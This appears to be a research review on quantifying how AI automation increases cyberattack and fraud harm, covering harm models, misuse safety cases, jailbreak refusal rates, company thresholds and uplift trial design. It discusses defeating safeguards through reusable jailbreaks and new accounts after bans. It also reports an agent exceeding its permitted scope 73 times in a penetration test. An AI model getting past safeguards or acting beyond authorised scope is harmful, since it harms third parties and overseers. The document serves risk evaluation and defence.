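Even without an exact human baseline, the costs allow a rough comparison. Rodriguez and colleagues assume an expert costs $500,000 a year, so the $168 spent on a GPT-6.2 Astra run would buy about 40 minutes of expert work. It seems very unlikely that a person could break into the network that quickly. The saving could therefore be large for a criminal who can get unrestricted access to such a model. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 runs.

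Real networks might be harder or easier to break into than the test range. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. The range also gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended. But the network was small and had no cloud systems or real users, who add both ways in and complexity. AISI also says better tools around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

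The missing security team may matter most, because avoiding defenders may be the new bottleneck when they are watching, and Zero Energy could not test that. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the model succeeded in every network attack simulation, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

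### Four factors multiplied together

A range result says little about how many people would use such an agent, how often, or how much damage they would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate all of this. Their model, from the research organisation SaferAI, calculates the expected annual harm from one type of attack as

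harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance that every required step succeeds × damage per success.

This extends the earlier three-factor product by splitting the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. In an invented example, 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year. An attack has six steps, each with a 70% chance of success, and a successful attack does $50,000 of damage.

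| Invented example | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.8% | 235 | $11.8 million |
| Each step succeeds 80% of the time | 26.2% | 524 | $26.2 million |
| All four factors rise by 30% | 15.3% | 517 | $33.6 million |
| Attempts per gang rise 20-fold | 11.8% | 4,706 | $235 million |

Raising every step from 70% to 80% multiplies the harm by 2.2, and raising all four factors by 30% multiplies it by 2.9. An evaluator who looked at each change separately might dismiss it as minor. The change in the last row increases harm far more than the others, without making any step more likely to work. It is the same 20-fold increase in attempts as in the earlier fraud example, where automation cut human time per target from 20 minutes to one.

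### How SaferAI filled in the numbers

Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, including amateur phishing, ransomware, infrastructure sabotage and state espionage. For each, they first estimated a baseline with little or no useful AI, using incident data, case studies and a review by a cybersecurity expert. Much of the data was two or three years old, which helped because few attackers were using AI then. But attackers publish little about their failures, so the chance of success per attempt was especially hard to estimate.

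They then linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws, which a model has to find, exploit or fix. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, experts estimated how large the factor would be if attackers had an AI able to solve it. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range.

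Modeling a single scenario, ransomware against small companies, took 50 estimates from each of nine cybersecurity experts. The experts discussed their differences in an online workshop and then revised their estimates. To combine the estimates, the researchers drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them through the model, which gave a range of possible harm as well as an average.

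The human panel covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ more than tenfold.

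With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it increased most for phishing by amateurs. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could hinder or mislead skilled attackers. Part of the fall may also be an artefact, because the baseline ranges included some very large values, which raise an average, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges without them. These narrower ranges could also have hidden some of the uplift in other scenarios.

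Murray and colleagues divide uplift into three types. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the number of attempts, which is the number of actors times the attempts per actor. Target uplift means that attackers can move on to larger or better-defended victims. It has no simple formula, so the researchers compared attacks on small and large targets. They found no clear sign of target uplift for ransomware, but possible signs of it for attacks on infrastructure.

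In the invented example where every factor is 30% higher, the efficacy uplift is 1.3 and the volume uplift is 1.69. A volume uplift of 1.69 could also come from 69% more gangs working at the old pace, or from the same gangs working 69% faster, so it is no better than incident counts for distinguishing the effect of new offenders from that of automation.

No single factor drove the increase across all nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per actor was not the largest contributor in any of them. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would bring a greater risk of arrest and that gangs lacked the infrastructure to launch them. Those limits are real. The result seems to contradict the case for worrying about automation, but the estimators could learn little from scores on hacking puzzles about cost, supervision or how many attacks could run at the same time.

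The benchmarks are an even weaker guide to fraud. Murray and colleagues found no benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people) that met their criteria, so they estimated the uplift for phishing from models' success at hacking tasks. The large increase in that scenario is plausible, but it is based on the simulated experts' general knowledge of what AI can write, not on a test of whether people believe what it writes.

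The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using the results to compare scenarios and set priorities. This is sensible, because the human and simulated experts disagreed by more than a factor of ten. The estimates for late 2025 are also out of date. The agents that solved Zero Energy are probably closer to the model's other setting, in which AI can solve every task in both benchmarks and the estimated harm was significantly higher.

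### Steps that depend on each other

The invented example treats the six steps as independent. But a company with weak passwords probably also has slow updates and poor monitoring, so an attack that gets through one step is more likely to get through the next. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time against half of all targets and 45% of the time against the rest. The average success rate per step is still 70%, but 37% of attacks get through all six steps instead of 12%.

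Now suppose that AI raises the success rate per step against the well-defended half of targets from 45% to 65%, which brings the average to 80%. The share of attacks that succeed rises only from 37% to 41%, because most of the successful attacks were on weak targets, where AI changed nothing. That is 1.09 times as many successful attacks, compared with 2.2 times in the simple calculation.

The simple calculation can also give an estimate that is far too low. If five steps succeed 82% of the time and one succeeds only 10% of the time, the average is again 70%. An AI that raises the hard step's success rate to 70% moves the average only to 80%, but multiplies the number of successful attacks by seven. An average pass rate across steps is therefore a poor input for a threat model.

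Murray and colleagues largely avoid this problem by asking for each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded. Multiplying these chances gives the correct chance that the whole attack succeeds if the estimates are accurate. But such conditional chances are hard for experts to estimate, especially when an attacker uses the same method several times in one attack. Multiplying pass rates from separate benchmarks does nothing to avoid the problem.

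In mass campaigns, a step can also fail for many targets at once. A phishing gang chooses its story and prepares its fake website once, then uses them on thousands of people. If the website doesn't work, every attempt fails. For one such scenario, the researchers set the shared preparation's chance of success to 100% and accounted for its quality in the later steps' chances of success. This simplifies the arithmetic but understates how much results would vary between campaigns.

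### Steps that attackers can skip

The formula also requires every step to succeed. Attackers often have alternatives if one method fails, and AI adds less when they already have them. An attacker with two independent ways in, each of which works 70% of the time, gets in 91% of the time. If AI raises both success rates to 80%, the attacker's overall chance rises only to 96%. Murray and colleagues' model allows for alternative methods within a step, but an attack still fails if any one step fails.

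A threat model can misjudge harm if it requires a step that attackers can skip. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal its victims' data and lock their systems, then demand money for both. Now it increasingly just steals the data. A threat model that required both steps would have counted these profitable attacks as failures and overestimated how much defenders could gain by preventing systems from being locked.

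### Defenders who react

Murray and colleagues hold defences constant because attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Dave Chismon, an official at the UK's NCSC, made a similar argument in September 2026. Martin reports him saying that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that attacks would probably grow as a result.

Defenders are improving too. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed over a thousand flaws in one month. According to Martin, Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Small defensive improvements also compound across the steps of an attack. If better security makes each step of a six-step attack 10% less likely to work, the attack's chance of success falls by 47%, almost enough to cancel a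 doubling in attempts.

Victims of fraud can also adapt. Warnings sharply reduced the success of the automated phone calls that Figueiredo and colleagues tested. If a huge increase in calls made people suspicious, a threat model that applied the success rate among unwarned people to every call would overestimate the harm. A model that used only the rate among warned people would underestimate the losses before word spread.

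For these reasons, it is more reasonable to assume a constant level of defence over a few months than over several years. The assumption is also more reasonable for organisations that are slow to install updates, since a fix doesn't protect them until they install it.

### Counting the effort of getting past safeguards

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and suggest that a later version could multiply the harm by the chance of getting that access. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead treats safeguards as slowing attackers down. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. This one is for a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm.

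The company first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid red-teamers then try to get answers from the assistant with its safeguards in place, and the company records how many requests each red-teamer gets answered in a given time. The company adds the time it takes to get a new account after a ban, which it estimates in a separate test. The resulting curve, E(*r*), gives the total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

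Next, the company estimates how an attacker's chance of success grows with the time they invest. If a novice makes *Q* requests a week, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks with an unguarded assistant. With safeguards, the novice needs *r*/*Q* + E(*r*) weeks to reach the same chance of success. The company combines this slower curve with an estimate of how long people would persist, and then with the number of attempts per year and the damage per success. The uplift is the resulting harm minus the harm expected without the assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the harm without an assistant contains the success curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

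In an invented example, 100 novices start planning an attack each year. With an unguarded assistant, an attack takes four weeks of work and has a 10% chance of success. Half of the novices would persist that long, so the expected number of successful attacks is five a year. If safeguards add eight weeks and only five novices would persist for all 12, the expected number falls to 0.5. If 0.2 attacks a year would have succeeded without the assistant, the safeguards cut its uplift from 4.8 to 0.3 successful attacks a year.

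Estimating how the effort red-teamers needed would affect harm is more useful than reporting whether they ever succeeded. A refusal rate alone isn't enough to make that estimate. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try had an independent chance of working, a misuser would need on average about 12 tries per request with Astra and 2.4 with Sol. At five minutes per try, that would take an hour with Astra and 12 minutes with Sol. But if one jailbreak works for every request, the misuser has to find it only once, and the refusal rate doesn't show how long that takes.

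In a mass fraud, the one-off effort of finding a jailbreak adds almost nothing per target. If a fraudster spends 20 hours finding one and reuses it against 10,000 people, the search adds about seven seconds per target.

The uplift model in the safety case also excludes most throughput uplift, because it holds the number of attempts per year constant and assumes that attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more. These simplifications are reasonable for a novice planning one catastrophic attack, but an automated fraud operation makes money by increasing both quantities. To adapt the model, a company would have to estimate victims per week instead of the chance of a single success, and test how often a fraudster must defeat the safeguards again.

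How quickly the company responds also matters. In the example, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access after an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed its limit. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden spread of a jailbreak that works on every request and find that the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a month is enough. They acknowledge that the argument works poorly where a few requests or a few days of misuse can cause serious harm. The automated fraud in the earlier example lasted 40 hours, so a one-month response would come too late to protect its victims.

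### What company and EU thresholds count

A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a company promises stronger safeguards. Two tiers of OpenAI's policy apply to cyberattacks. The April 2025 wording of the lower tier, High, refers directly to scale when it mentions removing bottlenecks. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol in the High tier.

The upper tier, Critical, emphasises difficulty. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". According to Thesis9, OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical, and AISI says the Zero Energy result supports that rating.

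End-to-end automation therefore counts in both the High and Critical tiers, but whether a model is Critical does not depend on the number of victims. An agent that ran a million simple frauds without supervision would meet neither definition of Critical, because it would use old methods on poorly defended people. It might count as High if OpenAI considered such frauds cyber operations.

Official warnings emphasize scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to help attackers work faster, more efficiently and at larger scale, without changing their goals much. Horne likewise attributed the danger to the scale at which people can now exploit old weaknesses, not to new methods of attack. A test for new strategies against hardened targets could miss much of this danger.

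Other frameworks differ in what they measure. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework set its cyber threshold in terms of the additional expected harm from high-impact attacks, which models like SaferAI's could estimate. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold but listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four risks, including large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The description of that risk mentions both automation and the scaling of attacks.

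None of these 2025 documents had a separate threshold for mass fraud. The closest was harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind and the EU included. A system that tricked huge numbers of people into sending money could arguably fall under it, although Google DeepMind's threshold was for high-stakes situations and severe harm.

The required amount of harm is another obstacle. OpenAI's April 2025 policy defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the phishing calculation's payoff of $136 per victim, a fraud would need more than 700 million victims to cause even $100 billion in losses. A company could therefore follow such a policy and still release a model that made fraud much cheaper, relying on usage rules and account bans to limit the harm.

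## How could an experiment isolate the effect of full automation?

Threat models and company thresholds depend on how much automation adds to an attack, and most estimates so far have come from expert judgement. A researcher could instead measure it by having people attempt the same operation with different amounts of AI help. Vaccaro and colleagues want experiments like this to become a routine part of AI safety testing. They use "harmful capability uplift" to mean marginal uplift over conventional tools.

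They recommend comparing at least three conditions: people with search engines and other ordinary tools, the AI system by itself, and people using the AI as they would in real life. The AI-only condition shows how much the person contributes, which Vaccaro and colleagues express as a ratio:

synergy = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher

Suppose people succeed in 10% of attempts without AI and 40% with it, while the AI alone also succeeds in 40%. Uplift is fourfold but synergy is 1, so the person may only be passing on the AI's work. That would be worrying for mass fraud, because a criminal could run many copies of the AI without the person.

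### Finding a safe substitute for the crime

Researchers can't ask volunteers to defraud people, so they need a harmless task on which AI makes about as much difference as it would to the crime. To find one, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring each task on features such as the expertise it needs, how easy it is to detect and how far it can scale. Their example uses 18 features, and a formula turns the scores into a measure of how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other.

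This is still only a sketch. In a worked example from biosecurity, the substitute has a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% chance of being valid, but the 88% is calculated from illustrative numbers. With the same numbers, a substitute with no similarity would have a 68% chance. The standard for "valid" is also low, since the two uplifts need a correlation of only 0.25, which would explain about 6% of the variation.

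A full check would also require measuring uplift on the dangerous task itself. Vaccaro and colleagues would start with pairs of safe tasks, so they would still have to assume that the results carry over to the real crime. For fraud, researchers could at least test whether uplift in getting people to install an app predicts uplift in getting them to make a small, refundable payment.

A review on PREreview, a site for comments on research papers, praises the proposal but objects that it treats tasks as separate units, so it could miss a model that helps with a crime through many harmless-looking subtasks. The reviewer also wants tests that last days or weeks, as a determined attacker's work would. Both objections matter for automation because it saves labour mostly by connecting the steps and keeping the work going.

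### A trial with people, an agent, and both together

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent comparison of this kind in penetration testing, in which testers attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by experience, and randomly chose one of each pair to use the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use any language model. Each participant had eight hours on an identical copy of the network. The researchers also ran the agent once alone under the same limits.

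| | People alone | People with the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified findings, average | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Severity score, average | 26.8 | 66.0 | 76 |
| Had findings in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

The agent alone produced more findings than the average person who used it. But it never reached the internal network, so the person seems to have made the difference in how far the attack got. Researchers who measured only one of these outcomes could have concluded either that the person was needed or that they weren't, depending on which outcome they chose.

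The evidence on the agent alone is weak, however, because an agent that reached the internal network in half of its runs would still fail a single run half the time. The agent-assisted work was also far from automated. All 20 participants began by handing over the whole task, but they then intervened 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight and a half minutes per participant. An approval takes seconds while a new plan might take half an hour, so a trial of automation should record how long people spend on interventions as well as how often they intervene.

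### Four arms

Nobody in Yu and colleagues' trial used AI for single steps only. To isolate the effect of automation, a trial has to put people who use AI that way and people who direct an agent in separate groups. This gives the trial four groups, called arms.

| Arm | What the person does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | Everything, with search engines and ordinary software | Nothing |
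| Single-step help | Connects the steps and carries out most of them | Drafts, translates or answers questions in a chat window |
| Directed agent | Sets goals, checks work, fixes problems | Carries out and connects the steps |
| Agent alone | Sets up the system, then leaves | Everything after that |

The three AI arms need to use the same model with the same safeguards. Models tend to refuse less often as agents than in chat, so a comparison with safeguards on would mix the effects of automation and fewer refusals. Switching the safeguards off in all three arms would isolate the effect of automation, and a second trial with them on would show what a criminal could get from the public product.

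Each operator gets the same amount of money and the same deadline. The researchers draw targets from a common pool in random order, so nobody can pick the easy ones. They also reset every account and system between runs. When Sperisen and colleagues tested agents on hacking challenges, one model took advantage of progress a different model had made earlier.

For every attempt, the researchers record whether it succeeded, how much money it cost and how many human minutes it took, including set-up, checking and repairs. They can then separate volume from quality:

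successes per human hour = attempts per human hour × successes per attempt

In the invented results below, each operator has up to 20 hours and $500.

| Invented example | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Human minutes per attempt | Money per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 40 | 10% | 4 | 30 | $0 |
| Single-step help | 60 | 12% | 7.2 | 20 | $0.05 |
| Directed agent | 240 | 10% | 24 | 5 | $0.50 |
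| Agent alone | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 0.12 | $0.50 |

Removing the person raises the number of successes from 24 to 40, even though each attempt is less than half as likely to work. If only 240 suitable targets existed, the agent alone would have about ten successes and the directed agent would still have 24. A trial that gave every arm the same number of targets would therefore measure only the drop in success rate per attempt. A larger budget would help only the agent working alone, because the directed agent is limited by human time rather than money.

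Having the same people work in two arms would reduce the effect of differences in skill, but the order of the arms could affect the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon in which one group planned an attack without a model and later revised the plan with one. A second group only planned without the model, and a third only planned with it. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so part of any improvement in the first group could come from having a second try. In a fraud trial, half the operators should therefore start with the agent and half without it.

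### Which arms the scam studies had

No scam study described so far had all four arms.

| Study | Ordinary tools | Single-step help | Directed agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, phishing | Yes | No | Partly, since a person could correct the profile or text | Yes, up to the click |
| Czybik and colleagues, phishing | Yes | No | No | Yes, up to the click |
| Gressel and colleagues, seven-day trust study | Yes | No | No | Yes, up to installing an app |
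| Heiding and Lermen, older volunteers | No | Yes | No | No |
| Figueiredo and colleagues, phone calls | No | No | No | Yes, for the call itself |

The biggest gap in the evidence is that no study in the table tests both single-step help and the agent alone. Also, no study gave every arm the same money and time and then counted how many people each could reach. The studies therefore provide much more evidence about the quality of automated scams than about their volume.

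### How many people a trial needs

A trial must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). To tell a success rate of *p* from a rate of *q* at those settings, the number of people per arm is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

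For the installation rates of 18% and 46% in the seven-day trust study, the formula gives 40 people per arm, and a slightly more exact version gives 43. Distinguishing a rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes about 4,700 people per arm, or almost 19,000 for four arms. The sample has to be this large because the difference is only half a percentage point, even though doubling the rate would matter a great deal in a mass fraud.

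Following published advice on AI trials would require even larger samples. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field.

| People needed per arm | 18% against 46% | 0.5% against 1% |
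|---|---|---|
| 80% power, 5% significance | 43 | 4,700 |
| 95% power, 5% significance | 70 | 7,700 |
| 80% power, 0.5% significance | 73 | 7,900 |
| 95% power, 0.5% significance | 107 | 11,800 |

The choice depends on how the result will be used. A company deciding whether to investigate a model further can tolerate false alarms, but a published claim that automation doubles fraud should meet the stricter standard.

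These numbers are right only if every target's response is independent, but one operator's targets all share that operator's skill, story and mistakes. With 100 targets per operator, a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes doubles the number of targets needed. The problem is worst for the agent alone, since a single set-up could contact all 4,700 people. A flaw in its plan would then affect every attempt, and the trial would precisely measure only how well that one plan works. Several people should therefore set up the agent independently.

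Volume is much easier to measure than quality. If operators' times per target typically vary by a factor of two, about 17 operators per arm would be enough to detect a twofold difference in speed, and automation may produce a much larger one. If it does, the trial would need only a rough measure of quality. If an agent reaches 20 times as many people per hour, its success rate has to fall to a twentieth, for example from 10% to 0.5%, before the gain disappears. Detecting that fall takes about 86 targets per arm if their responses are independent.

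### When success is rare

A trial can also turn out too small because fewer participants succeed than the researchers expected. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, but only five people in the internet-only group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) completed the core tasks.

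The models may still have made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following up such results with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of such an effect. This interval rules out a fivefold uplift but not a twofold one.

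Hong and colleagues learned more from the intermediate steps than from the final result. On 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the model group completed the step. A fraud trial could similarly record replies, clicks and promises to pay as well as the final result.

Such proxy outcomes are common enough to measure with a small trial, but they can rank the arms wrongly. Suppose an agent gets 20% of targets to click and a tenth of those pay, while a person gets 10% to click and a quarter of those pay. The agent gets twice as many clicks, but only 2% of its targets pay, compared with 2.5% of the person's. Researchers should therefore follow at least some targets in every arm to a later stage, such as the refundable payment.

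Simulated victims are a cheaper way to reach a large enough sample. At the cost of Squire's simulated sales, 4,700 conversations would come to roughly $70, whereas paying that many volunteers $5 each would cost $23,500. But Ren and colleagues found that the share of victims who lose money depends heavily on which model plays them. This would distort a comparison between arms less if it affected all arms equally, but it might not, because a simulated victim could find machine-written messages more natural than a real person would.

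A mixed design would use both simulated and real targets, each where it is most reliable. Human operators could work on simulated victims, so that the experiment measures the operators' labour without deceiving anyone, provided that the conversations were about as long as real ones. A smaller test with real people would then measure how often each arm succeeds.

### What counts as ordinary tools

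The baseline should include whatever a criminal could realistically buy with the same money. In the invented example, the people using ordinary tools left their $500 unspent. At the Russian wage from the phishing calculation, $5.47 an hour, they could have hired 91 hours of help, reached another 183 targets and had 22 successes instead of four. The agent alone would then have less than twice the baseline's successes, rather than ten times.

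Other AI models pose a similar problem. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies, and they stressed that uplift is always relative to a particular alternative because people already have some technology. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model adds to the ones criminals already have, while a government estimating the total effect of AI on fraud needs a baseline without any AI.

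A trial can serve both purposes by keeping the arm with ordinary tools and adding another agent that runs on the best open-weight model. The extra agent needs little human time. The no-AI arm is worth keeping even as AI becomes part of ordinary work. If evaluators compared each new model only with the last one, five successive 30% increases in harm could each look modest but together multiply it by 3.7.

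Keeping AI out of the control group is difficult. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally. Students or professionals who stand in for attackers also have different motives and constraints from real criminals, as Paskov and colleagues note, and a volunteer may give up sooner than someone whose income depends on the fraud.

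### How much work to put into the agent

A poorly built agent would make automation look less useful than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much training the users get, which tools and workflows surround the model, and how much computing time it may use. Where possible, the trial should vary these factors. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the agent had the same set-up whether it worked alone or with a person, so an agent built for unsupervised work might have got further.

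Testing two versions of the agent would be more informative than testing one. The first could be one that a novice can assemble in a day, and the second could be the best that a skilled team can build in a fixed number of hours. Comparing their results would show how much the uplift depends on technical skill. The developers should test their system on practice targets, stop changing it before the trial begins and report their hours separately, since building time matters most when there are few targets.

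Participants need preparation too. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups. Even so, those who used the models more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

### Results that are soon out of date

Trials take months, and the models improve in the meantime. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the RAND trial of hacking with chatbots mentioned earlier, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. RAND published the results in May, but the newer agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested had already overtaken them in April.

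Another estimate of progress is consistent with this. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the AI Security Institute's estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown almost fourfold in the nine months between August 2025, the date of the newest chatbots in the trial, and publication.

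Models can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more often after an update while the researcher's team was still working on its study. A trial therefore needs a fixed version of each model, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. It should also run the agents at the same time as the human arms, which RAND did not do.

### Deceiving people for research

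A realistic fraud trial has to deceive someone. Telling people exactly what to expect changes the result, as the warnings did in Figueiredo and colleagues' test, but people can't agree to a risk they haven't been told about. A reasonable compromise is to recruit people for a long study that they know may involve deception, wait several weeks before contacting them, and explain everything afterwards. An independent ethics committee should approve the plan first. The researchers should never keep money or real passwords, and they should let people withdraw their data.

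Experiments with longer scams are harder to justify, because someone who has spent weeks confiding in a false friend may be hurt even if they lose no money. Gressel and colleagues limited their test to a week of platonic conversation. A trial of full-length romance scams would probably have to use simulated victims.

The agents could also reach people who never agreed to take part. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the agent working alone went outside its permitted scope 73 times, and most people who directed it also went outside the scope at least once. Written instructions are therefore not enough, and a fraud trial should block contact with every address and phone number that doesn't belong to a consenting participant.

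The people who play the fraudsters also deserve protection, and they shouldn't leave with a working fraud system. They don't need to deceive anyone for researchers to measure labour. They could instead invite strangers to join a real survey, which also requires finding people, writing to them and answering their questions. Researchers would learn little about how well a lie works, but they could measure how many people one operator can handle in each arm.

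### Cheaper tests between trials

Nobody can repeat a four-arm trial for every new model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with models' scores on public benchmarks, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. A developer would run another human trial only for spot checks or when the predicted uplift exceeded a set limit.

There is not yet enough data to do this for fraud. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of uplift. Only five have an uplift ratio, and none covers fraud.

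Repeating only the agent-alone arm would be more practical, because it needs almost no human labour. Developers could run each new model against the same simulated victims and record how often it finishes, how often it gets stuck and what each attempt costs. The original trial would supply the human baseline, which probably changes more slowly than the models. Sperisen and colleagues' cheap retest showed that the conclusions of a 157-person trial no longer described what a novice could do.

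Such a test can show when a new human trial is needed, though not how many real people would be deceived. Suppose the directed agent in the original trial needed five minutes of human help per target, mostly because it got stuck. If a new model gets stuck a tenth as often, the old estimate of human labour is probably far too high, and the developer should repeat at least the directed-agent arm before relying on that estimate.
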